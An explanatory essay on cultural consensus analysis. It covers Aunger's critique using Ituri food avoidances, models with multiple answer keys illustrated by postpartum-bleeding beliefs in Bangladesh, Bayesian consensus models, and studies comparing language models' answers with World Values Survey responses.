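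Some of this connection may come from the questions themselves. A depressed person is likely to describe his family as less supportive and his job as less satisfying, which lowers his consonance score. Blood pressure is less open to this objection. *What You Know, What You Do, and How You Feel* summarises Dressler's original Brazilian research, in which people with higher consonance in lifestyle and social support had lower blood pressure, even after he allowed for age, weight, diet and socioeconomic status. He found the same in a second study ten years later.

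Dressler's explanation is that people who fall short of a shared standard feel like failures and receive less respect from others. But a decent home and supportive relatives might improve a person's health whatever the neighbours think. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look for possessions or habits that one community considers part of a good life and another doesn't, and check whether they go with lower blood pressure only in the first community.

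## Food avoidances in the Ituri Forest: does the result depend on who and what is asked?

Dressler and his colleagues had good reason to trust their Brazilian answer keys, which changed little when they repeated most of the work ten years later. Few researchers repeat their studies this way. In 1999 the anthropologist Robert Aunger argued that if more researchers did, they would often get a different answer key, even from the same community.

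Aunger had unusually good data for testing this. In the Ituri Forest, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a representative sample of 450 people from several ethnic groups had answered formal interview questions about the foods they avoided. The sample was large enough for him to draw smaller samples from it and treat each as if it were a complete study.

### One set of interviews, many answer keys

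Aunger varied which informants he included, for instance leaving out the youngest. He also selected sets of questions that might represent the subject better, and he coded the same responses in different ways. After each change he reran the standard consensus analysis. He considered the changes fairly natural, since an ethnographer could have ended up with any of these versions of the data through the accidents of fieldwork.

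The analyses produced significantly different answer keys. When Aunger drew random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group, the keys varied almost as much as keys from different groups did. He could also fairly easily put together a sample that failed the usual tests for a single answer key, although the food avoidances passed in all his other analyses. He later developed the critique in a book, *Reflexive Ethnographic Science*, again using the Ituri food taboos.

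The 1999 article only summarises these results and does not give the sample sizes, which strongly affect how much results vary by chance. Suppose a group has one answer key for 100 foods and every member has a competence of 0.5, so that each answer has a 75% chance of matching the key. The majority answers of two random samples of five people will differ on about 19 foods. With samples of nine, they will differ on about nine foods, and with samples of 25, on fewer than one. If Aunger's samples were very small, they would therefore have produced some of the variation he found even if the model were true.

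Larger samples can still give different results for foods that divide people evenly. If 52% of a population avoid a food, two samples of 25 will give opposite results almost half the time. No method could settle whether most of the population avoid that food by asking 25 people, but an answer key lists it the same way as a food that everybody avoids.

The comparison between ethnic groups is also ambiguous. The keys from one group may have been very unstable, or people in the different groups may have avoided much the same foods. Aunger mentions that agreement was not necessarily highest within ethnic groups, which gives some support to the second explanation.

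The choice of foods can matter even more than the choice of people. If everyone eats the same 80 of 100 foods and effectively answers at random about the other 20, the match method will give everyone a competence of about 0.89 on the full list but zero on the 20 doubtful foods alone. Both lists are valid, but the full list tests whether people agree about food in general, while the short list tests only whether they agree about the doubtful foods.

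Coding involves similar choices. A woman who has never come across a certain animal might tell an interviewer that she doesn't eat it. The researcher can count her answer as an avoidance or treat it as missing, and a few hundred such decisions could change the answer key.

What people say they avoid may also depend on both a shared rule and their own circumstances. If everyone in a village believed that children must not eat a certain animal but adults may, children and adults would give opposite answers about themselves. Leaving out the youngest informants would then change the result, although nobody disagreed about the rule. Asking "Who should avoid this?" would reveal the agreement. Aunger's summary does not rule out this explanation for some of the Ituri variation.

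### Competence and expertise

Informants' competence scores also depended on whom Aunger grouped them with. He accepts that this is sensible, because the score measures how close someone is to a group, but the change can be large. Suppose that two neighbouring peoples have the same answer to 70% of true-false items, and that a woman knows her own people's answers with a competence of 0.8. If a researcher analysed her answers together with those of a large sample of the other people, the same answers would earn her a score of only 0.32. Aunger objects that the analysis gives no reason to prefer one score to the other.

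Earlier studies had found that highly competent informants tended to be more intelligent or better schooled than others, or to have more typical experience, a central place in their social network or a recognised role as keepers of tradition. Romney had treated this link between competence and expertise as support for the model. Aunger looked for each of these characteristics among the high scorers in the Ituri and found none.

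That finding is a problem for Romney, but not very strong evidence against the model. Most adults may know about equally well which foods their neighbours avoid. If so, the differences between their scores would be mostly luck, which would not be related to schooling or intelligence. Aunger himself reports D'Andrade's observation that people who give the most common answers in word-association tests also tend to have the other characteristics of experts, although such tests have no right answers. If the link can appear where there is no body of knowledge to master, we can't conclude from its absence in the Ituri that there was no such knowledge there.

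### Agreement without a tradition

Aunger's other main argument, which does not depend on the Ituri data, is that agreement is a poor guide to whether people learned something from one another. Classing foods as hot or cold descends from the bodily humours of ancient Greek medicine, so people must have been teaching it to each other for centuries. Yet studies of these classifications, such as Weller's in Guatemala, have consistently found too little agreement for a single answer key.

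In 1990 Boster and Weller published the opposite case. As Aunger describes it, they asked Americans, who have no hot-cold system for food, to class foods as hot or cold. The Americans' answers were as consistent as those of a group with an explicit system. They apparently drew on shared knowledge of which foods are spicy and which are served hot. Boster and Weller could see this because they were American, but researchers from elsewhere who had only the answers would have had to conclude that Americans believe in humours.

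Boster had noticed something similar when he reviewed research on how people classify animals. Aunger quotes his remark that, ironically, the consensus model may work best when people agree because each has understood the task independently. Aunger thinks culture is what people learn from each other, so in his view Boster comes close to admitting that the model works best where there is no culture to study.

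These examples count heavily against using the method to infer that a system of beliefs is cultural when the researcher has no prior expectation, a use that Aunger says Batchelder and Romney recommended. The American answers show that agreement alone cannot support that inference. They count much less against the more modest claim that a group shares a set of answers, because the Americans did share one. To find out where those answers came from, a researcher could add foods that the local tradition classes as hot but that people serve cold and mild. Only informants who had learned the tradition would be likely to agree that those foods were hot.

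Aunger also found that researchers had been inconsistent about how much agreement they required. Romney and colleagues were reluctant to treat the answers to the general-knowledge quiz in Irvine as a cultural pattern, partly because the students' average competence was only 0.54. But several later studies claimed consensus with lower averages. One of them, by Romney and a colleague in 1994, also had eigenvalue ratios of about 2.5, below the customary minimum of 3. Aunger suspected that Romney and colleagues really objected to the quiz because its questions, which ranged from history to sport, did not seem to belong to one subject. If so, they had used their own knowledge of American life to interpret the statistics, much as Boster and Weller did with the foods.

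### Idealism and realism

Aunger blamed these problems on a mistaken idea of culture that he called idealism. An idealist thinks of a culture as a body of ideas that exists apart from the individuals who hold them, and tries to find the one true description of it. Aunger considered consensus analysis the idealists' best method, and therefore a fair test of their whole approach. The method's answer key describes beliefs that perhaps no single member holds in full, and its competence scores rank people by how close they come to an imaginary ideal informant.

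He thought that defining culture as shared belief was arbitrary, because every belief begins with one person. If a belief becomes cultural only when enough people have adopted it, its nature must change at some point, and he asked whether that point was 51%, 75% or 90% of the population.

Aunger, like Wallace, rejected the usual idealist reply that people need to share beliefs to live together. He added a finding from social psychology that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. If people feel that they belong to a like-minded group whether or not they do, a society can be stable without its members sharing beliefs. The tendency has exceptions. The husbands in Riyadh, for example, underestimated how many others shared their opinions.

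Aunger's alternative, realism, defines a belief as cultural if a person learned it from someone else. On this definition, a taboo that a man learned from his uncle is part of culture even if they are the only two people who observe it. If the man gives up a food because it once made him ill, his avoidance becomes cultural only when he teaches it to someone else. The anthropologist Dan Sperber had proposed an "epidemiology" of beliefs along these lines, and Aunger recommended it. Researchers would study how ideas pass from person to person, which ones people adopt and how they change on the way. They would describe a group by the distribution of its beliefs. For example, they might report that 60% of a people avoid a certain animal and that most of those learned to do so from their parents, rather than report that the people as a whole avoids it.

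Under Aunger's definition, the manioc names that some Aguaruna women learned from relatives would be cultural, even though their neighbours used different ones. The definition is harder to apply when people combine what others taught them with their own experience, as Foster's villagers in Tzintzuntzan did when they explained their illnesses. The principle of hot and cold is cultural by this definition, but many of the villagers' diagnoses are not. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask where each belief came from, and people often don't remember.

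Aunger also had a political objection. He cites the anthropologist Roger Keesing, who warned that people may follow the same values, at least on the surface, even though those values serve the interests of some of them and harm others. Aunger therefore thought it more interesting to ask who creates a consensus than whether one exists. The consensus model cannot show who created it, because two people who agree get the same scores whether one persuaded the other or frightened him.

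He accepted that a researcher may sometimes need to describe a group by a single value, for instance when discussing its norms, and asked only that the researcher make clear how widely the group's members share it. A careful user of the consensus model could agree to that without becoming a realist.

### Romney's reply

Romney replied in the same journal that year. He defended the model as a statistical tool that, like others, assumes proper sampling. It also assumes a coherent domain, meaning a set of items that informants regard as belonging to one subject. Pooling many people's answers to reduce error is ordinary statistical practice. Horowitz (2009), in *A review of consensus analysis methods*, quotes Romney's claim that the model and systematic data collection provide "precise, testable, and replicable knowledge" that researchers could not obtain without them. Romney also presented an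 analysis in which informants' competence was significantly related to how many children they had. Aunger had looked for this kind of link in the Ituri and had not found it.

Romney had a good case on sampling, and Aunger partly conceded it in a footnote. He admitted violating several unwritten rules of consensus analysis by constructing samples, recoding answers as missing and using multiple coding schemes on the same data, and so presenting many more results than the method's supporters consider legitimate. In the main text, however, he maintained that his procedures were within the bounds of common practice. Both statements could be true if an ethnographer might run any one of these analyses but would not normally run them all. Anyone who tries enough samples will eventually find one that fails, so the failure rate matters, and Aunger does not report it.

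Still, nobody can check whether a researcher has followed unwritten rules. Two careful ethnographers could code the same interviews differently, get different answer keys and publish one each, and their readers would have no way of knowing that the other key existed. The results are replicable, as Romney promised, only if researchers make such choices in the same way or at least report how different choices affect the results.

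His defence of pooling is right about reliability, but it can lead to claims that reliability does not support. In a 1996 article on kinship terms, Romney and his co-authors argued that the group's combined answers are a better estimate of what is in a person's mind than that person's own answers, because combined answers are so much more reliable. Aunger thought they had assumed, rather than shown, that every departure from the group is a measurement error. The assumption is plausible for kinship terms, since an English speaker who once puts "nephew" in an odd place has probably made a slip. It is much less plausible when a man tells an interviewer that he doesn't eat monkey.

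Pooling can make even weak agreement look solid. If people's ratings correlate with one another at an average of r, the average ratings of two separate samples of n people will correlate at about

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation between two people's answers about hot and cold in Guatemala was 0.13. In a population with that little agreement, the averages from two samples of 23 people would correlate at about 0.77, and those from two samples of 450 at almost 0.99. Yet a typical member's own answers would correlate with the average at only about 0.36. A researcher who gets the same averages twice learns that they are stable, but hardly anything about how many people hold the views they describe.

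### Deciding who the group is and what the subject is

Romney's conditions do not determine which population to sample. A researcher could draw flawless random samples from the whole Ituri Forest, from one of its ethnic groups and from a single village, and obtain three different answer keys. An opinion pollster also has to choose a population, but usually makes a narrower claim, such as that 60% of the adults in a country hold some view, whereas an anthropologist who writes about "the culture" of a people implies that the boundary around that people is real.

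Horowitz advises marketing researchers to study groups with clear boundaries. He notes that many consensus studies have dealt with small communities, such as the Lacandon Maya, where a researcher might be able to question everyone. He also suggests using the method to test whether national borders are cultural borders. A researcher can test a proposed border by analysing the two sides separately and together, but the method cannot search all the ways of dividing a population, such as by religion, age or occupation, to find the right one.

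Confusing agreement between groups with agreement between individuals can also make agreement seem greater than it is. Horowitz points out that when Schwartz and Bardi compared values across countries, they correlated each national sample with the average for all of them, in effect treating each country as one informant. Anthropologists instead correlate individual informants with one another. Because averages from large samples are so stable, national averages can correlate strongly even when people within each country disagree a great deal.

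A better way to choose the items is free listing, in which anthropologists ask people to name everything they can think of that belongs to the subject. The 27 diseases in Weller's study came from 20 Guatemalan women who named and described all the illnesses they could think of. If the items that most people mention are also the ones they mention first, the list probably reflects a subject that they recognise. Free listing keeps the researcher from making up the list herself, although she still has to decide which rarely mentioned items to keep.

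Free listing works less well for values than for diseases. It is best suited to things with one-word names, because people who answer in phrases produce many different items, and the researcher must choose among them more arbitrarily. Some values have short names, such as honesty, but D'Andrade also had to use phrases such as "having peace and quiet". Horowitz doubts that the model suits personal attitudes at all, since answers on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" may not reflect a common truth. He recommends asking about attributes of something outside the informant, such as whether a disease is contagious.

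Researchers can ask about values in that way. Horowitz describes a study by Kristina Jaskyte and Dressler, who asked employees of 19 non-profit organisations to rate how characteristic each of 23 values was of their workplace. Each group has a clear boundary, because it consists of an organisation's employees, and they are all describing the same thing. But their answers concern what the organisation stands for, not their personal values.

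## Childbirth in Bangladesh and feeling loved in the United States: one answer key or several?

Horowitz advised researchers to study groups with clear boundaries, but those boundaries are often unknown. A researcher may question 100 people who look like one community, find an eigenvalue ratio above 3 and publish a single answer key, even though some of her informants follow a different one. A short calculation shows how many of the 100 can follow a different key before the ratio falls below 3.

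### How a divided group passes the test

Suppose all 100 people have a competence of 0.8, but 80 follow one answer key and 20 follow another that is unrelated to it. Two people with the same key have a corrected agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while two people with different keys match only by chance and have a corrected agreement of zero. The agreement matrix then consists of two blocks. If each person's agreement with themselves also counts as 0.64, each block has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to the number of people in it times 0.64. The two eigenvalues are 51.2 and 12.8, a ratio of 4.

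The ratio is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, however much these people know, because competence cancels out. The group passes the 3 to 1 rule even though a fifth of its members hold different views, and it would fail only if that minority exceeded 25%. The average score on the first factor, 0.64, would not look suspicious either.

This idealised case assumes a questionnaire so long that chance matches even out, so the 20 have scores of exactly zero. In real data, their scores would scatter around zero and about ten would be slightly negative, which might lead a careful researcher to re-examine the data.

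Two keys usually overlap, because people who disagree on some questions tend to agree on others, and the overlap makes a division harder to see. Suppose the 100 people split evenly, 50 to each key, and the two keys have the same answer to 80% of true-false items. The corrected match between the keys is 0.6, so two people from different halves have a corrected agreement of 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The eigenvalue ratio is again 4, and everyone has a positive score of about 0.72. These results pass all the usual tests. Yet the group is evenly split on one question in five, and for those questions the published key contains whichever answer happened to get slightly more weight.

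Two answer keys can also be exact opposites. If 80 people follow one key and 20 follow the other, members of different groups have a corrected agreement of −0.64. A single factor reproduces the whole agreement matrix, with a score of 0.8 for the majority and −0.8 for the minority, and the second eigenvalue is zero. A researcher who looked only at the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second would wrongly conclude that there was a perfect consensus.

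The US Senate comes close to this. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) analysed 19 votes from 2005 and 2006 that the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, considered important to its members. The first factor was 25 times the size of the second, but more than half the senators had negative scores. The Republicans, who held 55 of the 100 seats, had mostly voted one way and the Democrats the other.

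### Spirits, placentas and two kinds of birth attendant

Heavy bleeding is the leading cause of maternal death worldwide, and a woman who gives birth at home depends on the people around her to recognise the danger. In Matlab, a rural area south-east of Dhaka, Bangladesh, about half of all births in 2005 took place at home. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) studied what women and birth attendants there believed about the signs, causes and treatment of bleeding after childbirth. They asked how to tell whether a population has more than one answer key, how the keys differ, and how far each person draws on each. They identified two keys, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ("skilled") attendants.

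Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) describe the interviews in detail in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*. Eighty people first listed the signs, causes and treatments they knew. The researchers combined these terms into 234 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this a cause of that?" and asked 149 informants to answer them. Ninety-eight were lay women, 37 were traditional attendants, and 14 were skilled attendants, including doctors, nurses and midwives.

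The researchers left out the skilled attendants and fitted the standard one-key model to the other 135. The model fitted well, with an eigenvalue ratio above 5 and no negative scores. Average competence was 0.59, so a typical pair gave the same answer to about 67% of the questions. The traditional attendants and the lay women did not differ significantly on any question.

To see whether people agreed more within their own group, the researchers then compared pairs of informants. On average, pairs of skilled attendants gave the same answer to 78% of the questions, pairs of traditional attendants to 69%, and pairs from different groups to 67%. The skilled attendants differed significantly from the traditional ones on 15 questions and from the lay women on 20. Most of these questions concerned spirits, a placenta that stays in the womb, or what to do about either.

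| Share answering "yes" | Skilled attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| Does a retained placenta cause it? | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| Does immediate breastfeeding treat a womb that has not closed? | 93% | 32% | 26% |
| Must a woman bleed after birth to cleanse the womb of old blood? | 29% | 95% | 92% |
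| Are women with many children at greater risk? | 100% | 32% | 14% |
| If spirits cause the bleeding, does the family go to a clinic doctor? | 86% | 38% | 23% |

Fourteen people are 9% of 149, far below the quarter that would make the test fail, and they differed sharply from the others on fewer than one question in ten. If the researchers had analysed everyone together, the ratio would almost certainly have stayed above 3. The resulting answer key would have included the belief that spirits cause dangerous bleeding, and the doctors and midwives would have received lower competence scores than many of their patients. That key would have correctly described what most people in Matlab believed, but the people running a health programme also need to know that a second key exists, who follows it and where it differs.

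The researchers found the division because they already knew which informants had medical training. With so few skilled attendants and 234 questions to test, they could detect only very large differences, so the two answer keys may differ on more questions than the counts suggest. Some of the difference may also come from how the questions were worded. An attendant who thinks that spirits never cause bleeding has no straightforward answer when asked what a family does about bleeding caused by spirits. She may say what families should do, while a lay woman says what they do.

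The answers also did not fully reflect what happened at real births. Sibley and colleagues collected detailed accounts from 18 women who bled heavily and from the people who cared for them. Spirits came up as a cause in only one account, and the family turned to a traditional healer in only two. The belief that bleeding cleanses the womb did more harm, because it led several families to wait. Nearly everyone except the skilled attendants held both beliefs, so the strength of the consensus would not have shown which mattered more.

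### Estimating competence, difficulty and guessing together

In the original method, the researcher treats her estimates of competence as exact when she works out the answer key, which made some answers to the Irvine quiz look too certain. Bayesian consensus models estimate all the unknowns together, including competence and the answer key. The researcher specifies a prior, which is the range of values she considers plausible for each unknown before seeing people's responses. The analysis then gives a posterior, the range that remains plausible afterwards.

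For true-false questions, the model describes each response in two steps. The first determines whether the informant knows the answer, which depends on the person's competence and on the item's difficulty. If both run from 0 to 1, the odds of knowing the answer are

[competence/(1 − competence)] ÷ [difficulty/(1 − difficulty)]

A person with a competence of 0.7 has 7 to 3 odds of knowing the answer to an item of middling difficulty (0.5), or a 70% chance. On an item with a difficulty of 0.7, the odds fall to 1 to 1. In the second step, a person who does not know the answer guesses, and their guessing bias is the probability that they guess "true".

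A computer starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns, including the answer key, and changes them a little at a time. It spends more steps on values that fit the responses better and were more plausible under the prior. After thousands of steps, the values it has visited approximate the posterior. If an item's answer is "true" in 90% of those steps, the estimated probability of "true" is 0.9, which accounts for uncertainty about which informants are competent.

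Most of these models are also hierarchical, meaning they treat each person's competence as a draw from a distribution for the whole group. If someone gets a high score on ten questions, perhaps by luck, their estimated competence will be closer to the group's average than their score alone would suggest. The more questions a person answers, the less their estimate depends on the group.

Including item difficulty in the model solves a problem with the Guatemalan data, where a model with equally difficult items assigned a probability near 1 to one answer about tonsillitis although the informants split 14 to 10. The probability would have been lower if the model had allowed for tonsillitis being hard to classify. With values, however, the difficulty parameter can hide a disagreement. If half of a group approves of divorce and half disapproves, the model can estimate a single shared answer and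 a high difficulty for the question, as though half the people had failed to learn what their group thinks.

### What makes people feel loved

Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, applied a Bayesian consensus model to feeling loved, a subject that seems much more private than disease. They asked ordinary people, through an online crowdsourcing service, whether various everyday scenarios were signs of being loved. They wanted to know whether respondents agreed, how closely each one matched the common judgement, and how people responded when unsure.

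The model estimated each respondent's ability and each scenario's difficulty. It also separated willingness to guess, the chance that someone who does not know will answer at all, from guessing bias, the tendency of those guesses to be "yes". A simple count of "yes" answers would have mixed the two together. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, had developed a model of this kind for social surveys, in which people often answer questions they have no firm view on.

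The respondents shared an answer key, although they differed in how well they knew it and in how they dealt with uncertainty. The key includes love outside romance. *How much we express love predicts how much we feel loved*, a later study of daily life, reports that other research also found that people recognise loving moments outside romantic relationships.

This result shows that people can agree about the signs of a feeling, just as they can about the signs of an illness, but they may still differ in what makes them feel loved. A woman who dislikes being hugged may know that most people take a hug as a sign of love. Her answer would earn her a high ability score, but we could not infer her own feelings from it.

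Guessing bias is also hard to interpret here. Suppose two people match the key equally well on the clear scenarios, but one says "yes" to nearly all the doubtful ones. The model counts this as guessing bias, but that person may feel loved more easily, which would be a real difference in outlook.

The study of daily life repeatedly asked people to move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how loved they felt at that moment. It relied on the earlier consensus about which scenarios are loving to argue that respondents largely shared an understanding of love. That consensus is reasonable evidence that they understood the word similarly, but it cannot establish that two people who put the slider at 70 feel equally loved.

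### Models with several answer keys

In 2012 Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the Bayesian model for true-false questions to groups with several answer keys. Each informant follows exactly one key, and the researcher does not have to know which. The computer estimates the keys and assigns informants to them at the same time. If someone's answers fit another key better, the computer tends to move that person to it, which changes the estimates of both keys.

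Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, built a similar model for answers on a continuous scale, such as the position of a slider. Each item has a value T in the informant's key. The informant forms a private judgement, Y, which misses T by a random error. The error tends to be larger for difficult items and for less competent people. The informant then reports an answer, X, which depends on how he uses the scale:

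Y = T + error

X = aY + b

The number b shifts all of a person's answers up or down, and the number a spreads them out or squeezes them together. The calculation uses log odds instead of the raw scale to keep every answer between 0 and 1.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary informant who judges how radioactive three kinds of fish are. The values in the answer key are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the informant has a shift of 1.5 and a spread of 0.75. Without random error, he would rate the fish at about 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93. He ranks them correctly but considers them all fairly dangerous, and in the model this difference comes from how he uses the scale.

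With ratings of importance, that interpretation is open to the same doubt as a guessing bias. Someone who rates every virtue low may use sliders cautiously or may not care much about virtue. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* applies a related model to research teams that analysed the same data and then rate the evidence. It calls a tendency to choose lower ratings "scepticism". A team might be sceptical out of habit or because it found a flaw in the data.

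Models with several keys rest on a simple extension of the rule that two people's agreement is the product of their competences. The correlation between the answers of two informants, i and j, is now a product of three terms:

(i's correlation with i's key) × (j's correlation with j's key) × (the correlation between the two keys)

The last term is 1 if both people follow the same key, which gives the old rule again. It is 0 if their keys are unrelated and −1 if their keys are opposites. The calculations for 100 people use these cases.

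The researcher still has to choose the number of keys. Anders and colleagues recommend counting the eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, then fitting the model with several numbers of keys near that count. The researcher uses each fitted model to simulate 500 sets of answers and calculates their eigenvalues. A model passes if the eigenvalues from the real answers resemble those from the simulated ones. The researcher keeps the smallest number of keys that passes.

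They tried this on simulated answers to 30 items from 60 informants, 20 for each of three answer keys. The model with one key reproduced only the first of the three large eigenvalues, and the model with two keys reproduced only two. The models with three and four keys both passed, but the one with four assigned no one to its fourth group. The model with three keys assigned all 60 informants to the right group.

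A second check tests whether the items need separate difficulties. If all items were equally hard, people's private judgements would be about equally scattered on each one. The researcher measures how much the scatter varies from item to item and compares it with the variation in data generated from the model. In the simulated example, the model with equal difficulties failed this check and the one with separate difficulties passed.

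In larger simulations, Anders and colleagues recovered keys with as few as six followers using 30 items, or 25 followers using nine items. These results are encouraging, but the simulated informants answered as the model assumes, and each key was drawn independently of the others. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalues may not reveal additional groups that are small or whose keys are similar to the main one. The skilled attendants in Matlab were a small group whose key overlapped heavily with everyone else's, so a check based on eigenvalues might have accepted one key for the whole sample.

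Because the model assumes that each informant follows one key, it also can't answer the last question Hruschka and colleagues asked, which was how far a person draws on each key. A traditional attendant who has taken a course at a clinic might blame a retained placenta for some bleeding and spirits for the rest. The model would have to put her in one group and treat the answers she drew from the other group's key as error.

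Other versions handle other kinds of answer. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) covers ratings in ordered steps, again with several possible keys. *The Interval Consensus Model* combines answers given as ranges, such as the span of probabilities people think the word "seldom" covers. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) introduced CCTpack, a free program that fits models with several keys to true-false, ordered and continuous answers.

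Field researchers have adopted these tools unevenly. In rural Namibia, *Social learning is critical to breastfeeding success* used CCTpack to fit a Bayesian model with item difficulties and checked it against simulated data. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* still relied on the 3 to 1 rule, but it also measured how far the agreement between pairs predicted by the one-key model differed from the observed agreement. It ran the analysis on the whole sample and then separately for town and country. Splitting the sample this way is sensible if the important division is between town and country, but it would not reveal one between, say, churches.

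### Telling a subculture from noise

Anders and colleagues also asked 66 people to rate how important 30 habits were for good health, from not smoking to drinking plant-based milk. The eigenvalues initially suggested two keys. The two-key version with equally difficult items reproduced the eigenvalues but failed the second check. The two-key version with a separate difficulty for each item passed that check but underestimated the second eigenvalue. The three-key version with equally difficult items passed both checks, so the researchers chose it.

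The analysis put 39 people in one group, 14 in another and 13 in the last. The largest group attached little importance to avoiding genetically modified food, and the other two attached much more. The group of 14 was wary of animal products, while the group of 13 favoured them. These answer keys seem like views real people might hold. The researchers had also asked people separately how concerned they were about healthy living, and average concern was 77% in the largest group, 87% in the group of 14 and 83% in the group of 13.

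The evidence for three groups rather than two is weak, however. Anders and colleagues admit that the third eigenvalue was hardly larger than those after it. They also report a score that combines a model's fit to the data with a penalty for complexity, where lower is better. It was 9,044 for one key, 9,001 for two and 8,996 for three, so nearly all the improvement came from the second key. A third key and separate item difficulties are also partly competing explanations of the same irregularities, which might arise because the 13 people have a view of their own or because some of the habits are harder to judge.

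Mueller and Veinott had to make a similar choice when they sorted the senators. Their method also assigns people to groups and estimates each group's answers, though it is not Bayesian. They chose the number of groups using a score that penalises every additional group. Without using party labels, they found two groups made up almost entirely of Democrats and two of Republicans. The two Democratic groups differed on five of the 19 votes and the two Republican groups on three. Whether moderate Democrats count as a separate group or as Democrats who sometimes vote against their party depends on how much dissent a group may contain. The researchers chose a limit of 5%, and a higher one might have left only the two parties.

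They also reanalysed Weller's Guatemalan data. They found one group for contagion, as Romney and colleagues had, but two for hot and cold remedies, where the original analysis had found no shared beliefs. The two groups tended to agree about 13 of the diseases. On the other 14, one group thought contagious diseases needed hot remedies and the rest cold ones, and the other group thought the reverse. Answers about remedies correlated with answers about contagion at 0.79 in one group and −0.85 in the other.

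The second correlation adds little to the first, since Mueller and Veinott chose these 14 diseases because the groups disagreed about them. But the computer did not use the answers about contagion to form the groups, so the link with contagion is evidence that people were not choosing remedies at random. Group membership was also related to age and number of children.

It is less clear that the town had two answer keys. Romney and colleagues had analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately and found no dominant factor among them. The new groups may not have matched the old division, or people within each group may have agreed only loosely, which this version of the method allows. The score shows that two groups describe the answers better than one, but it cannot show that either group agrees closely enough to share a set of beliefs, or whether people learned their rule from one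 another. A person who thinks remedies should depend on contagion has only two rules to choose from, so people could have reached the same rule independently.

Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, used a prior that allows any number of keys, so researchers don't have to fix the number beforehand. The computer can create a new key for people whose answers fit none of the existing ones. Gürkan and Suchow also used numerical descriptions of words and images from neural networks to predict a group's answers to questions it hadn't been asked. The approach predicted consensus better than the standard model in several areas, including food, leadership and humour. But the prior still contains an assumption about how readily new keys should appear, so the researcher indirectly influences the number of groups.

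Additional evidence can help more than another statistical criterion. The small group in Matlab was convincing because its members had training that the others lacked and their answers differed on the subjects it covers. For the health survey, a researcher could group people using half of the questions and then see whether the 13 still agreed unusually well on the other half. She could also question them again a month later, as Boster did with the Aguaruna. If they agreed unusually well in both tests, noise would be an unlikely explanation. But these people had answered the survey through a link posted online, so she would need a new sample to learn whether their view was common elsewhere.

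## The World Values Survey and language models: consensus among people and among models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. If someone asks it whether the state should support the unemployed, its answer may be common in one country and rare in another. To find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble, researchers usually ask it questions from an existing survey and compare its answers with people's. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their values and beliefs since 1981 and covered about 65 countries in its latest round.

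Most of these comparisons reduce each country to an average or a set of percentages. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. For each question, they compared the share of a country's respondents who chose each option with the probability that a model built by their company, Anthropic, assigned to that option. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

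The model's answers could also be far more one-sided than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, but only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

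Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging people's answers was a simplification and that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions".

As with the American polls on the environment, percentages don't show whether the same people take opposite sides on many questions. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the population says "yes" to each of 20 questions. In one country the same people say "yes" every time, so there are two opposing answer keys. In the other, each person's answers are unrelated to one another, so there is no answer key, even though the percentages are identical.

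Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that a model can come close to a country's average answers without reproducing how people's answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to have a bigger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Under one method of questioning, Mistral came about as close to the average American answers as one Western country comes to another. But on a measure of how much the patterns between answers differ, pairs of countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, and Mistral was 1.62 away from the Americans.

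### Ten countries, twelve domains and ten models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, addressed the problem that Durmus and colleagues had left open. They applied the informal consensus model to World Values Survey data from five "single-culture" countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five "multi-culture" countries with much more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). The survey sorts its questions into 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption, and they used 146 questions.

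Ten language models answered the same questions for each country under six instructions. In most of these, the researchers asked how someone from the country would answer, and in one they told the model to answer as a citizen. They treated the resulting 60 rows of answers per country as 60 informants.

For each country and domain, they estimated one answer key from the people and another from the models. They rounded each key to the nearest answers on the scale and calculated the share of items on which the two matched. They also compared how much of each group's agreement matrix the first factor explained, calculated as the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A higher value for the models means that they agreed with one another more closely than people did.

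| Domain | Match, single-culture | Difference in variance explained, single-culture | Match, multi-culture | Difference in variance explained, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 0.80 | +0.18 | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 0.88 | +0.12 | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | +0.15 | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| Economic values | 0.32 | +0.08 | 0.28 | +0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
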